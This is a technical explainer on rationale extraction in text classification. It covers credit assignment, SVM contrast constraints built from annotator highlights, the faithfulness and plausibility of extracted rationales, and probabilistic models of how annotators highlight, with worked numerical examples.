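# Rationale extraction for text classification and the credit-assignment problem

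## Rationales and the credit-assignment problem

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review. A classifier learns the task from examples that people have already labelled. A rationale is a subset of the words of a text that supports its label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. Researchers use rationales in two ways. People who label training texts can highlight rationales, and a learning algorithm can use the highlights as extra information about why each label is right. A trained model can also pick out a rationale, which its developers then show to readers as an explanation of the model's prediction. Both uses are difficult because a label belongs to a whole text, which may have hundreds of words, and only some of those words account for the label. Finding those words is a form of the credit-assignment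 problem.

### From words to labels

A classifier works on numbers, so the text first has to be converted into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest scheme has one feature per word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which introduced human rationales to text classification, used this scheme on 2,000 film reviews. Its vocabulary was the 17,744 words and punctuation marks that occurred at least four times in the collection. Each review became a list of 17,744 ones and zeros, which were then scaled so that every review's vector had the same length. These features don't record word order, so "not funny, just tedious" and "not tedious, just funny" produce the same list.

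A linear classifier holds one number, a weight, for each feature. To score a text it adds up the weights of the words that occur in it, plus a constant $b$:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_k w_k x_k$$

A score above zero gives the label "positive" and a score below zero gives "negative". A word with a large positive weight pushes every review that contains it towards "positive", a word with a large negative weight does the opposite, and a word whose weight is near zero makes little difference. Training adjusts the weights to put the labelled examples on the correct side of zero.

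### What counts as a rationale

A human rationale is one that a person has highlighted, usually while labelling the text. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark words and phrases that would tell someone to see or not to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". They asked for enough highlights to give convincing support but told annotators not to hunt for every one, so a human rationale of this sort is usually good but incomplete evidence for the label.

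An extracted rationale is a set of words that a model or an algorithm chooses from a text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) require these words to form short, coherent pieces of text and to be enough on their own to yield nearly the same prediction as the full text. In one of their examples, a beer review gives the beer's look five stars, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The choice of words is represented by a mask, a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word dropped. In their system, one model (the selector) chooses the mask and another (the predictor) assigns the label from the remaining words.

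Explanations can also be free text. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, call rationales extractive when they are parts of the input and abstractive when they are comments about it in unrestricted vocabulary. "The reviewer was bored throughout" could be an abstractive rationale for a review that never uses the word "bored". Both kinds are common. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, found 65 datasets of human explanations, which they sort into highlights, free text and structured explanations. The literature on rationale extraction uses only the extractive kind. This has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can delete an extractive rationale from the text, or delete everything else, and see what happens to the prediction. Free-text comments can't be tested this way because they aren't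 part of the text.

### Credit for decisions, parts and words

The classic statement of the credit-assignment problem is in Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field published in January 1961. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions but gets only one clear result, a win or a loss. If it wins, Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He cited Allen Newell's doubt that "win, lose or draw" carries enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Newell proposed breaking the game into goals and subgoals so that the program gets feedback many times in each game, and Minsky endorsed this approach.

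An easier policy is to share the credit equally. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions, each receiving a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only in machines whose decisions are nearly independent of one another, and which are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He cited a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs by generating 64 random instructions, running them, and crediting each instruction whenever the whole program succeeded. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so crediting instructions one by one should not be expected to work well.

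Words also work in groups. For example, "gripping" is praise, but "not the most gripping" is a complaint. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, make the general point that a feature has no well-defined worth on its own, because it may be useful only in combination with another feature, or only when no correlated feature already serves the same purpose.

Since 1961 researchers have divided the problem according to what receives the credit. When credit is assigned over time, the problem is to determine which of a program's many moves led to a much later reward. This version arises in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and Sutton (1984) named his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, after it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning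 the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They add that the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly understood.

Structural credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a network's parameters to blame for an error. The standard tool is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to compute how a small change in each parameter would alter it. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats backpropagation as the canonical example. Agogino uses the term differently in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, where the structural problem is to work out what each agent in a team contributed to a common task.

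The problem of assigning credit over time does not arise in text classification, because the learner gets the correct label for every training text immediately. Backpropagation, or a simpler method in a linear model, adjusts the parameters. The remaining problem is assigning credit among the features of the input. Zaidan and colleagues write, "The learning algorithm must tease out which features were actually responsible." They add that this takes a lot of training data and often a lot of computation.

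### A case with two reviews

A small example shows that labels alone do not determine the weights. The training data are two film reviews, each cut down to three words. The negative review contains "tedious", "remake" and "Carrey", and the positive one contains "funny", "sequel" and "Hanks". The constant $b$ is zero, and the model must score the negative review −1 and the positive one +1. The table lists four sets of weights that do this, and the score each set gives a new review containing "tedious", "sequel" and "Hanks". Unlisted words have weight zero.

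| Weights | Negative training review | Positive training review | New review: "tedious, sequel, Hanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tedious −1, funny +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| remake −1, sequel +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Carrey −1, Hanks +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −⅓ on each word of the negative review, +⅓ on each word of the positive one | −1 | +1 | +⅓ |

All four solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the one that puts the weight on "tedious" and "funny" classifies the new review correctly. A common learning method would choose the even split in the last row. A support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier that Zaidan and colleagues trained, minimizes the sum of the squared weights while separating the examples by the required margin. That sum is ⅔ when the credit is spread over six words and 2 when it all goes to one pair. The support vector machine therefore divides the credit equally,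 much as in Minsky's million-decision example, and misclassifies the review of a tedious sequel with Tom Hanks as positive.

More data can help. If the new review were labeled "negative", it would rule out every row except the one with "tedious" and "funny". But a real vocabulary is large, and with 17,744 weights and 2,000 reviews, the weights can change in at least 15,744 independent directions without altering any review's score. And if Jim Carrey happened to appear only in films that the reviewers disliked, more reviews from the same source would keep "Carrey" looking like evidence. A feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a reason for it is called a spurious cue.

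A person who highlights "tedious" in one review and "funny" in the other shows which pair of words supports the labels, information that the labels alone don't provide. She can do this because she knows what the words mean and knows that the cast list isn't evidence for either label. The 2007 training method uses such highlights by requiring the classifier to be less confident in a label when the highlighted words are removed. A classifier that put its weights on "remake" and "sequel", or on "Carrey" and "Hanks", would not meet this requirement.

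Real highlights can include words that deserve little credit. In "The romance was enchanting", for example, most of the credit presumably belongs to the last word. Zaidan and Eisner therefore describe a highlight as leaving a smaller credit-assignment problem, confined to the features in and around the marked phrase. Annotators would find it hard to pick out features directly, because one word can trigger several. In "Apple shares up 3%", the word "Apple" may trigger separate features for its exact string, lower-case form, dictionary form and part of speech, and an annotator can't show which one she means by highlighting the word. Highlights also remain usable when someone later trains a different classifier with different features.

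### What to learn from, and what a model used

Now suppose that training settled on the weights for "Carrey" and "Hanks", and the finished model labels the original negative review correctly. Which word accounts for the label?

For someone who wants to improve the learner, the answer is "tedious", because a classifier of film reviews ought to rely on that word. The answer is "Carrey" for someone who wants to know why this model gave this label. No other word in the review has any weight, so the model would have given the same score to a rave that mentioned him. Human rationales are evidence about what a learner should come to rely on. Extracted rationales, when developers offer them as explanations, are claims about what a finished model relied on for one prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both are presented as highlighted words.

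The weights of a linear classifier show which words the model used. In a neural network, the effect of each word can depend on the words around it, so there is no comparable list of weights. People have built methods for extracting rationales for this reason.

This matters in practice to people who have to check a prediction before acting on it. Lei and colleagues mention medicine, where predictions inform treatment and doctors need to be able to verify what a prediction is based on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but misrepresents the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because it gives him a reason to trust a forecast whose real basis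 he has never seen.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish these using two terms already in use in the field. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people; for a rationale, this means how well it matches what people consider good evidence. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's prediction depended on. For the model with weights on the actors' names, the rationale "tedious" is plausible but unfaithful, while "Carrey" is faithful but implausible. A developer would much rather see "Carrey", because it exposes a fault that "tedious" would hide.

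Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of judging explanations by whether they improve users' decisions. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached any prediction.

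They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will be wrong. A single counterexample is therefore weak evidence about whether a method is faithful enough to be useful on a given task.

This doesn't mean that plausible explanations tend to be unfaithful. For free-text explanations by language models, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as scored by GPT-4o, and the paper's own measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. Even a solid correlation across models wouldn't show that the particular explanation in front of the judge is faithful.

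### Measuring the two

Experimenters measure plausibility by comparing an extracted rationale with a human one for the same text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, divides the number of words the two have in common by the number of words that appear in either. If a person highlights "so badly put together" and a model extracts "badly put together", they share three words out of four, which gives 0.75. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match, so this pair matches, though it would not under an exact-match rule.

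Faithfulness needs a test on the model itself. DeYoung and colleagues propose two, both of which delete words and watch the model's confidence. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to label $j$ on text $x$, where $j$ is the label the model predicted for the full text. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text with the rationale removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

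$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Suppose a model predicts that a review is negative with 0.90 confidence. Its confidence is 0.85 given only the rationale and 0.40 given the review without it. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both are good results. The name "sufficiency" is a little unfortunate because the score measures a loss, so lower is better. Here, the rationale alone produces nearly the same confidence as the full text. The high comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale greatly reduces the model's confidence. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that confidence rises when the rationale is removed, which is a bad sign for the rationale.

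Sufficiency and comprehensiveness catch different failures. For example, a review might call a film both "tedious" and "dull", with either word enough for the model. If the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full review, it could be 0.85 on the rationale "tedious" alone and also 0.85 with that word removed, because "dull" remains. Sufficiency is then a good 0.05, but comprehensiveness is a poor 0.05 because the rationale omits "dull", which also supports the prediction. Selecting the entire review scores well on both measures but explains nothing, so comparisons are only fair between rationales of similar length.

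When a method gives every word an importance score without choosing a subset, someone has to decide how many words to count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many of the top-scoring words as people highlight on average in that dataset. Alternatively, they take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and average the results. On film reviews, with this averaging and one neural classifier, words in random order scored 0.058 on comprehensiveness and 0.330 on sufficiency. The best of the three scoring methods they tried reached 0.187 and 0.093. The comparison with random words is useful because deleting half of any review is likely to affect a classifier's output somewhat, and a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

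DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to models whose predictor receives only the words that a selector has kept. They regarded such rationales as faithful by construction, because the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg would not exempt these models. They hold that a claim that a model is interpretable by design has to pass the same tests as any other explanation.

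## Human highlights as constraints on a classifier

In the example with two film reviews, highlights on "tedious" and "funny" settled which words deserved the credit. Zaidan and colleagues built this idea into the training of a support vector machine. Their method keeps the ordinary training procedure and adds one requirement for every phrase an annotator highlighted.

### From a highlight to a constraint

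Write $x_i$ for the features of training review $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. An ordinary support vector machine looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that give every training review a score of at least 1 in the right direction:

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i$$

The slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$ lets a review fall short of the requirement, with a penalty for doing so. With a slack of 0.4, a positive review may score 0.6 instead of 1, and with a slack above 1, its score may be negative. Without slack, one mislabelled review could distort all the weights.

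Now suppose an annotator highlights "tedious experience" in a negative review. Deleting that phrase and leaving everything else in place produces a contrast example. A review with eight highlights yields eight contrast examples, each missing a different phrase. The classifier ought to be less sure that the review is negative when some of the evidence has gone. If $v_{ij}$ is review $i$ without its $j$th highlighted phrase, the requirement is

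$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu\,(1 - \xi_{ij})$$

The margin $\mu$ sets how far the score has to move. The constant $b$ drops out because both scores contain it. The constraint doesn't fix a label for the contrast example, which is sensible because a review that has lost one complaint out of eight is still negative. Each constraint has its own slack variable, $\xi_{ij}$. At a slack of 1, deleting the phrase may leave the score unchanged, and above 1, deleting it may even make the classifier more confident.

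The left-hand side resembles the comprehensiveness measure of DeYoung and colleagues, but it measures the drop in the score instead of a probability, does so for one phrase at a time, and is used as a training target.

Training then minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}} \sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij}$$

The first term keeps the weights small, the second penalizes reviews that miss their margin, and the third penalizes contrast examples that miss theirs. The parameters to tune are $C$, $C_{\text{contrast}}$ and $\mu$. Zaidan and colleagues advise setting $C_{\text{contrast}}$ below $C$ if the highlights are less reliable than the labels. Every highlight counts equally, so a review with fifteen highlights affects the weights more than a review with three. Zaidan and colleagues considered reducing the influence of heavily highlighted reviews but assumed that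 more highlights mean more evidence.

No new software is necessary. Dividing the contrast constraint by $\mu$ gives

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_{ij}) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} = \frac{x_i - v_{ij}}{\mu}$$

which has the same form as the constraint for an ordinary review. The experimenter can therefore add each $x_{ij}$ to the training set as a pseudoexample with label $y_i$, charge its slack at $C_{\text{contrast}}$, and run a standard program. The one adjustment is to switch off the constant $b$ for pseudoexamples.

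The subtraction cancels every word that the deletion didn't affect. Since the features record only whether a word occurs, a highlighted word stays in the pseudoexample only if it occurs nowhere else in the review. In "the romance was enchanting", "the" and "was" almost certainly occur elsewhere, so they usefully drop out and get no credit from the highlight. Unfortunately, if "tedious" appears in two separate highlights, it also drops out of both pseudoexamples, because deleting either phrase leaves the other in place.

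### A worked example

Take a negative review with 100 distinct words. Scaling its vector to length 1 makes each word's coordinate $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Let $\mu$ also be 0.1, and suppose that neither "tedious" nor "experience" occurs outside the highlighted phrase. The contrast example has zeros for those two words and otherwise matches the review, since it keeps the review's scaling factor. The difference is 0.1 on each of the two words, and dividing by $\mu$ turns this into 1. The label is −1, so with no slack the constraint is

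$$-(w_{\text{tedious}} + w_{\text{experience}}) \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_{\text{tedious}} + w_{\text{experience}} \le -1$$

The phrase then contributes at least 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 towards a negative score. This is a tenth of what the ordinary constraint requires from the whole review, so eight or nine such phrases would provide most of the required amount.

The constraint fixes only the sum of the two weights, so −1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 0 and −1, −½ and −½, or −3 and +2. As in the two-review example, the preference for small squared weights favours the even split. The highlight has therefore reduced the credit-assignment problem from 100 words to two, but "experience" still gets half the negative weight.

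More highlights can settle how to divide the weight between "tedious" and "experience". Suppose an annotator marks "unforgettable experience" in a positive review that also has 100 distinct words. That adds the constraint $w_{\text{unforgettable}} + w_{\text{experience}} \ge 1$. A negative weight on "experience" makes this constraint harder to meet, and a positive weight makes the earlier one harder to meet, so the solution with the smallest weights is −1 for "tedious", +1 for "unforgettable" and 0 for "experience". Without such a highlight, the classifier has to learn the division from the ordinary labels, which it can do if "experience" appears in both positive and negative reviews.

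### What the highlights added

Zaidan and colleagues used Pang and Lee's collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, written before 2002 by 312 people. The collection is a little artificial because it includes only reviews with rather high or rather low star ratings, though most still mix praise, criticism and plot. One of the three researchers highlighted 1,800 reviews, working from the correct labels and marking an average of 8.55 phrases per review. The other 200 reviews formed the test set, which the classifier has to label from the plain text, without highlights.

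With 1,600 training reviews, adding the contrast constraints raised the accuracy of an ordinary support vector machine from 88.5% to 92.2%, which is about 16 errors instead of 23 on 200 test reviews. Each accuracy figure averages nine runs on overlapping training sets. The improvement was statistically significant at every training size tested, from 200 reviews upwards.

The results for small training sets deserve some caution because Zaidan and colleagues tuned the parameters by cross-validation over all 1,800 reviews, even for classifiers trained on only 200. Someone with only 200 labelled reviews couldn't do that. The ordinary classifier had the same advantage in tuning $C$, but the method with highlights had three parameters to tune.

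They also trained ordinary support vector machines on altered reviews to find out where the useful information was. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews made the classifier significantly worse than one trained on the full text, so the highlights covered much of the usable evidence. Training on only the highlighted phrases was worse still. A classifier trained that way cannot learn from evidence the annotators didn't highlight, and the guidelines explicitly allowed them to leave some out. Its training data also lacks the plot summaries and cast lists that fill much of a real review.

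Another variant used each highlighted phrase as a separate short training text. It did somewhat better than lumping the phrases together, but worse than the ordinary classifier. These short texts closely resemble the pseudoexamples in the successful method, which gave the best result in the experiment when combined with the full reviews, so the highlights work as a supplement to the text.

Annotators needn't highlight everything, either. With highlights on only half of the 1,600 training reviews, accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 88.5% with no highlights and 92.2% with highlights on every review. At any given number of training reviews, Zaidan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between highlighting 800 of them and highlighting any larger number. Results were much the same when they simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random fraction of the highlights on every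 review. They suspected that real lazy annotators would do better than simulated ones, because people in a hurry mark the most obvious phrases, which may be the most useful for learning. The simulation couldn't test this because it sampled one diligent annotator's highlights at random.

### Time and agreement

To measure how much work highlighting added, Zaidan and colleagues gave four annotators 150 reviews in three groups of 50. They only labelled one group, only highlighted another (with the label supplied), and did both for the last. Two were paid students and two had co-written the paper.

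| Annotator | Label only, minutes per kilobyte of text | Label and highlight, minutes per kilobyte | Ratio | Highlights per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (student) | 0.252 | 0.399 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| A2 (student) | 0.112 | 0.505 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| AX (author) | 0.150 | 0.288 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| AY (author) | 0.422 | 1.01 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

For three of the four annotators, highlighting roughly doubled the labelling time. The paper's explanation is that a person has to read the review and notice some evidence to label it anyway, so the extra work is mostly marking that evidence. All four were faster doing both jobs together than separately. A2 is the exception on the ratio, seemingly because A2 labelled very quickly, at about 28 seconds a review. Someone who labels by skimming has done less of the reading that highlighting requires.

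The short annotation time also depends on the instruction not to hunt for every phrase. When DeYoung and colleagues later hired two people to highlight 200 of these film reviews comprehensively, each review took an average of five minutes. Spoken explanations are slow too. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to judge each response in a conversation for helpfulness or harmlessness, then about five times as long to explain their reasoning aloud. Zaidan and colleagues had hoped to save time by collecting highlights passively, with eye tracking. *PERSONAJUDGE* tried a different passive signal, logs of what people did in the interface. These took no extra effort to collect, but they were the least useful signal for predicting people's judgements.

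The annotators agreed fairly well on what counted as evidence but less well on how much to mark. Between 76% and 91% of each annotator's highlights overlapped with a highlight by at least one other annotator. Annotator AY marked 80% of the phrases that A1 marked, while A1 marked only 40% of AY's. The measure is lenient because a single shared word counts as overlap.

In a few cases, annotators highlighted overlapping text as evidence for opposite labels. AX marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive review, and AY marked part of the same sentence as evidence for a negative one. If "numerous" and "flaws" occur nowhere else in that review, AX's highlight produces a pseudoexample that contains both words and is labeled "positive". This pushes the weight of "flaws" in the wrong direction, though other reviews can still lower it because the constraint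 applies to the sum of the word weights.

### Highlights against more labels

Zaidan and colleagues hypothesized that annotators' time is sometimes better spent highlighting phrases than labelling more texts. Their accuracies and timings allow a rough check. The table's unit of time is the time needed to label one review. It first assumes that highlighting doubles this time, then uses A2's ratio of 4.5.

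| Reviews labelled | Reviews also highlighted | Accuracy | Time at ratio 2 | Time at ratio 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7% | 2,400 | 4,400 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2% | 3,200 | 7,200 |

An annotator with time to label 1,600 reviews could instead label and highlight 800. Compared with 800 plain labels, the extra labels add 1.6 percentage points and the highlights add 2.4. Highlighting only half of the 800 seems even better, since it reaches 89.2% in three quarters of the time. This option takes no longer than labelling 1,600 reviews if labelling and highlighting a review takes less than three times as long as labelling alone, which was true for three of the four annotators. The comparison can't be made for an annotator like A2, because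 it would need more than the 2,000 labelled reviews in the collection.

The advantage at equal time is 0.8 points, or between one and two reviews in a test set of 200. Zaidan and colleagues reported that when labelled reviews were plentiful, extra highlights often brought a significant gain, and a larger one than extra reviews did, but that their experiments had not established that the difference was significant. The accuracies also depend on one author's highlights, and the paper does not report how long that author spent on the 1,800 reviews. A year later, Zaidan and Eisner wrote of the same study, "The benefit justified the extra time", which is more than the data had shown.

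The 2008 paper, which is mainly about a probabilistic model of how people highlight, did at least show that the benefit didn't depend on a single annotator. Zaidan and Eisner reran the contrast method with three new annotators on 100 reviews each. Accuracy rose by one or two points for each of them, and by three for the original annotator on the same reviews. With 20 reviews, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.2 points. All of these gains are small for a test set of 200.

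The case for highlighting is strongest when there are no more texts to label. Someone who has already labeled all 1,600 reviews can't gain the 3.7 points by labeling more. Zaidan and colleagues also thought film reviews were close to the worst case for added annotation time, because the annotator marks eight or nine phrases to support a single yes-or-no label. They expected a smaller overhead in tasks such as marking relations between people and companies, where each label is harder to decide and needs fewer highlights, but they didn't time such a task.

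*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported, "rather unexpectedly", that rationales generated by an algorithm were just as helpful as human ones. If that holds for a given task, the annotator's time might be better spent on labels. The reported gains from human rationales are also for linear classifiers. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) write in *What to Learn, and How* that learning from rationales has since "proven elusive in practice".

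### Judging words out of context

Another way to learn what annotators know is to show them single words and ask which ones matter. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, tried this with eight people on topics such as baseball versus hockey, or news stories about company earnings. Judging a word or short phrase took 2.8 seconds on average, and labelling a document took 14.3. The experimenters compared the answers with the 20 most informative features for each topic, computed from the fully labelled collection. People found 65% of these features, and 58% of the features they marked were among the 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%. One participant couldn't reliably tell earnings stories from acquisition stories, yet she missed only six of the 20 features for earnings.

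To use the answers, Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the value of every marked feature by 10. A feature ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to move the score by the same amount, and because a support vector machine penalizes squared weights, the penalty for relying on that feature falls by a factor of 100. This helped most when labels were scarce. With seven labelled documents about Hurricane Mitch, the classifier's F1 score (an average of precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) rose from 0.04 to 0.60 in a simulation that used people's recorded answers. On earnings it rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The advantage was limited to early training. Even with an ideal choice of features, restricting the vocabulary no longer helped once the classifier had 1,000 labelled documents, whereas the film-review highlights were still adding 3.7 points at 1,600.

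Druck, Mann and McCallum, in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, dispensed with labelled documents altogether. Their annotators assign words to classes, such as "puck" to hockey. Training then maximizes

$$-\sum_{k} D\big(\hat{p}_k \,\|\, \tilde{p}_k\big) - \sum_j \frac{\theta_j^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\tilde{p}_k$ is the model's average prediction over the unlabelled documents that contain word $k$, and $\hat{p}_k$ is a target, typically 90% for the class the annotator chose. The divergence $D$ is zero when the two match. The second term penalizes large weights $\theta_j$, with $\sigma$ setting how strictly, which tends to spread credit across words that occur together. If "goal" often appears alongside "puck", "goal" gets some weight too, though nobody labelled it. This helps when the added word is real evidence for the class. But if Jim Carrey's name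 kept appearing alongside "tedious", "Carrey" would also get weight, whereas a contrast constraint never covers a word outside the highlighted phrase.

In a test with three people, labelling words was 3.7 times faster than labelling documents. One person got a better classifier for IBM versus Mac newsgroup posts from 30 seconds of labelling words than from 12 minutes of labelling documents. Later work collected labels on both words and documents, for example with DUALIST, the interactive tool presented in *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011).

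The weak point of the approach is deciding which words to ask about. Druck and colleagues also used the film-review collection, with a simulated annotator. When they used the true labels to pick 50 candidate words, the annotator accepted about 44 of them and the F1 score was 0.797. Without the labels, they had to draw candidates from automatic clusters of words that tend to occur together. The annotator then accepted fewer than five of the 50, and the score fell to 0.623, about as good as training on 20 labelled reviews. For baseball versus hockey, clustering produced 11 words that the annotator accepted and a score of 0.915. Sport has its own vocabulary, whereas clusters from film reviews presumably reflect genres and plots more than opinions.

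People can also misjudge words they see out of context. One participant in the 2006 study didn't mark "ct" as relevant to earnings, and realized that it stood for "cents" only when she read the articles. Zaidan and Eisner add that the method works only for features people can understand, such as words, and not for complicated syntactic patterns. A person who highlights phrases while reading sees each word in its sentence and doesn't depend on anyone to propose the right words, but highlighting takes longer. In the 2007 study, labelling and highlighting together took between 10 and 20 seconds per highlighted phrase, including reading, against about three seconds to judge a single word. None of these studies compared the two methods on the same texts for the same number of hours, so the choice between them depends on the kind of task. Judging single words seems better for topics with a distinctive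 vocabulary and almost no labelled documents, and highlighting seems better for opinions that the reader has to find in the text.

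## Modelling how annotators highlight

Under the contrast constraints of Zaidan and colleagues, "experience" gets half the credit for a highlight on "tedious experience" unless other reviews indicate a different split. But a human reader can guess that "experience" was highlighted because people tend to mark whole phrases. Zaidan and Eisner built this guess into a probabilistic model of how an annotator who already knew the right weights would choose what to highlight. A learner can then use the model to infer the weights from the highlights.

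### One set of weights in two factors

Let $x_i$ be a review, $y_i$ its label (+1 or −1) and $r_i$ the annotator's highlights. The classifier has a weight for each word, collected in $\theta$, and a second, much shorter list of numbers, $\phi$, describes the annotator's style. Training looks for the $\theta$ and $\phi$ that maximize

$$\prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

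multiplied by a prior that favours small values of both.

The label factor, $p_\theta$, is an ordinary classifier over the same 17,744 words as in 2007. It adds up the weights of the words in the review to get $S$, and the probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-2S})$. The highlight factor, $p_\phi$, is the probability that this annotator would mark exactly these words.

The method works because $\theta$ appears in both factors. If annotators keep marking "tedious" in negative reviews while its weight is close to zero, the model gives those highlights a low probability. Training can raise that probability by making the weight more negative, even if the label factor gets slightly worse.

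New reviews have no highlights, so the finished classifier uses only the label factor. Training reviews without highlights also contribute only their label factor, and if no reviews are highlighted, the method reduces to ordinary training. Zaidan and Eisner point out that if one annotator calls a review positive and another calls it negative, the learner can still pick up positive words from the first annotator's highlights and negative words from the second's.

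### Credit inside a highlight

A highlight leaves a smaller credit-assignment problem, because some features of the highlighted phrase prompted the annotator to mark it and others were, in the paper's words, "innocent bystanders". In "not the most gripping banquet on film", the combination of "not" and "gripping" presumably prompted the highlight, and "banquet" was included because it was in the same phrase.

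Zaidan and Eisner split the highlight factor into a channel part and a language part. The channel part links highlights to the words that influence the classifier's output. The language part describes what highlights look like regardless of the classifier's weights, such as how long they tend to be and whether they stop at punctuation.

Both parts belong to a conditional random field, a model that assigns a probability to a whole sequence of tags at once. Here each word gets the tag I if it is inside a highlight and O if it is outside. The probability of a tag sequence is

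$$p_\phi(r \mid x, y, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\phi \cdot g(r, x, y, \theta)\big)}{Z}$$

where $g$ is a list of features of the tagged review, $\phi$ holds one weight for each feature, and $Z$ sums the numerator over every possible way of highlighting the review, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The channel part has just two features:

$$g_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{m:\,r_m = \text{I}} B_{10}(y\,\theta_{x_m}), \qquad g_{\text{antirel}} = \sum_{m:\,r_m = \text{I}} B_{-10}(y\,\theta_{x_m})$$

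$$B_s(a) = \frac{\log(1 + e^{as}) - \log 2}{s}$$

The sums run over the highlighted words. The quantity $y\,\theta_{x_m}$ is positive if word $m$ supports the review's label and negative if it supports the opposite one. Both versions of $B$ are zero when this quantity is zero. $B_{10}$ rises almost in a straight line for supporting words and flattens out at about −0.07 for opposing ones. $B_{-10}$ flattens out at 0.07 for supporting words and falls steeply for opposing ones. The weight $\phi_{\text{rel}}$ therefore measures how strongly an annotator tends to include supporting words, and $\phi_{\text{antirel}}$ measures how strongly she avoids opposing ones. Both functions are smooth, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in a word's weight would alter the probability of the highlights.

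Zaidan and Eisner give the example of "succeeds" in a positive review. Its weight was 0.13, and the fitted style parameters were $\phi_{\text{rel}} = 14.68$ and $\phi_{\text{antirel}} = 15.30$. Then

$$B_{10}(0.13) \approx 0.0848, \qquad B_{-10}(0.13) \approx 0.0452$$

$$14.68 \times 0.0848 + 15.30 \times 0.0452 \approx 1.94, \qquad e^{1.94} \approx 7$$

The odds that the annotator highlights "succeeds" are about seven times the odds for a zero-weight word in the same position. If the zero-weight word had odds of 1 to 10 (a probability of 9%), "succeeds" would have odds of about 7 to 10 (41%). In a negative review, the odds for "succeeds" would be about one seventh of those for the zero-weight word.

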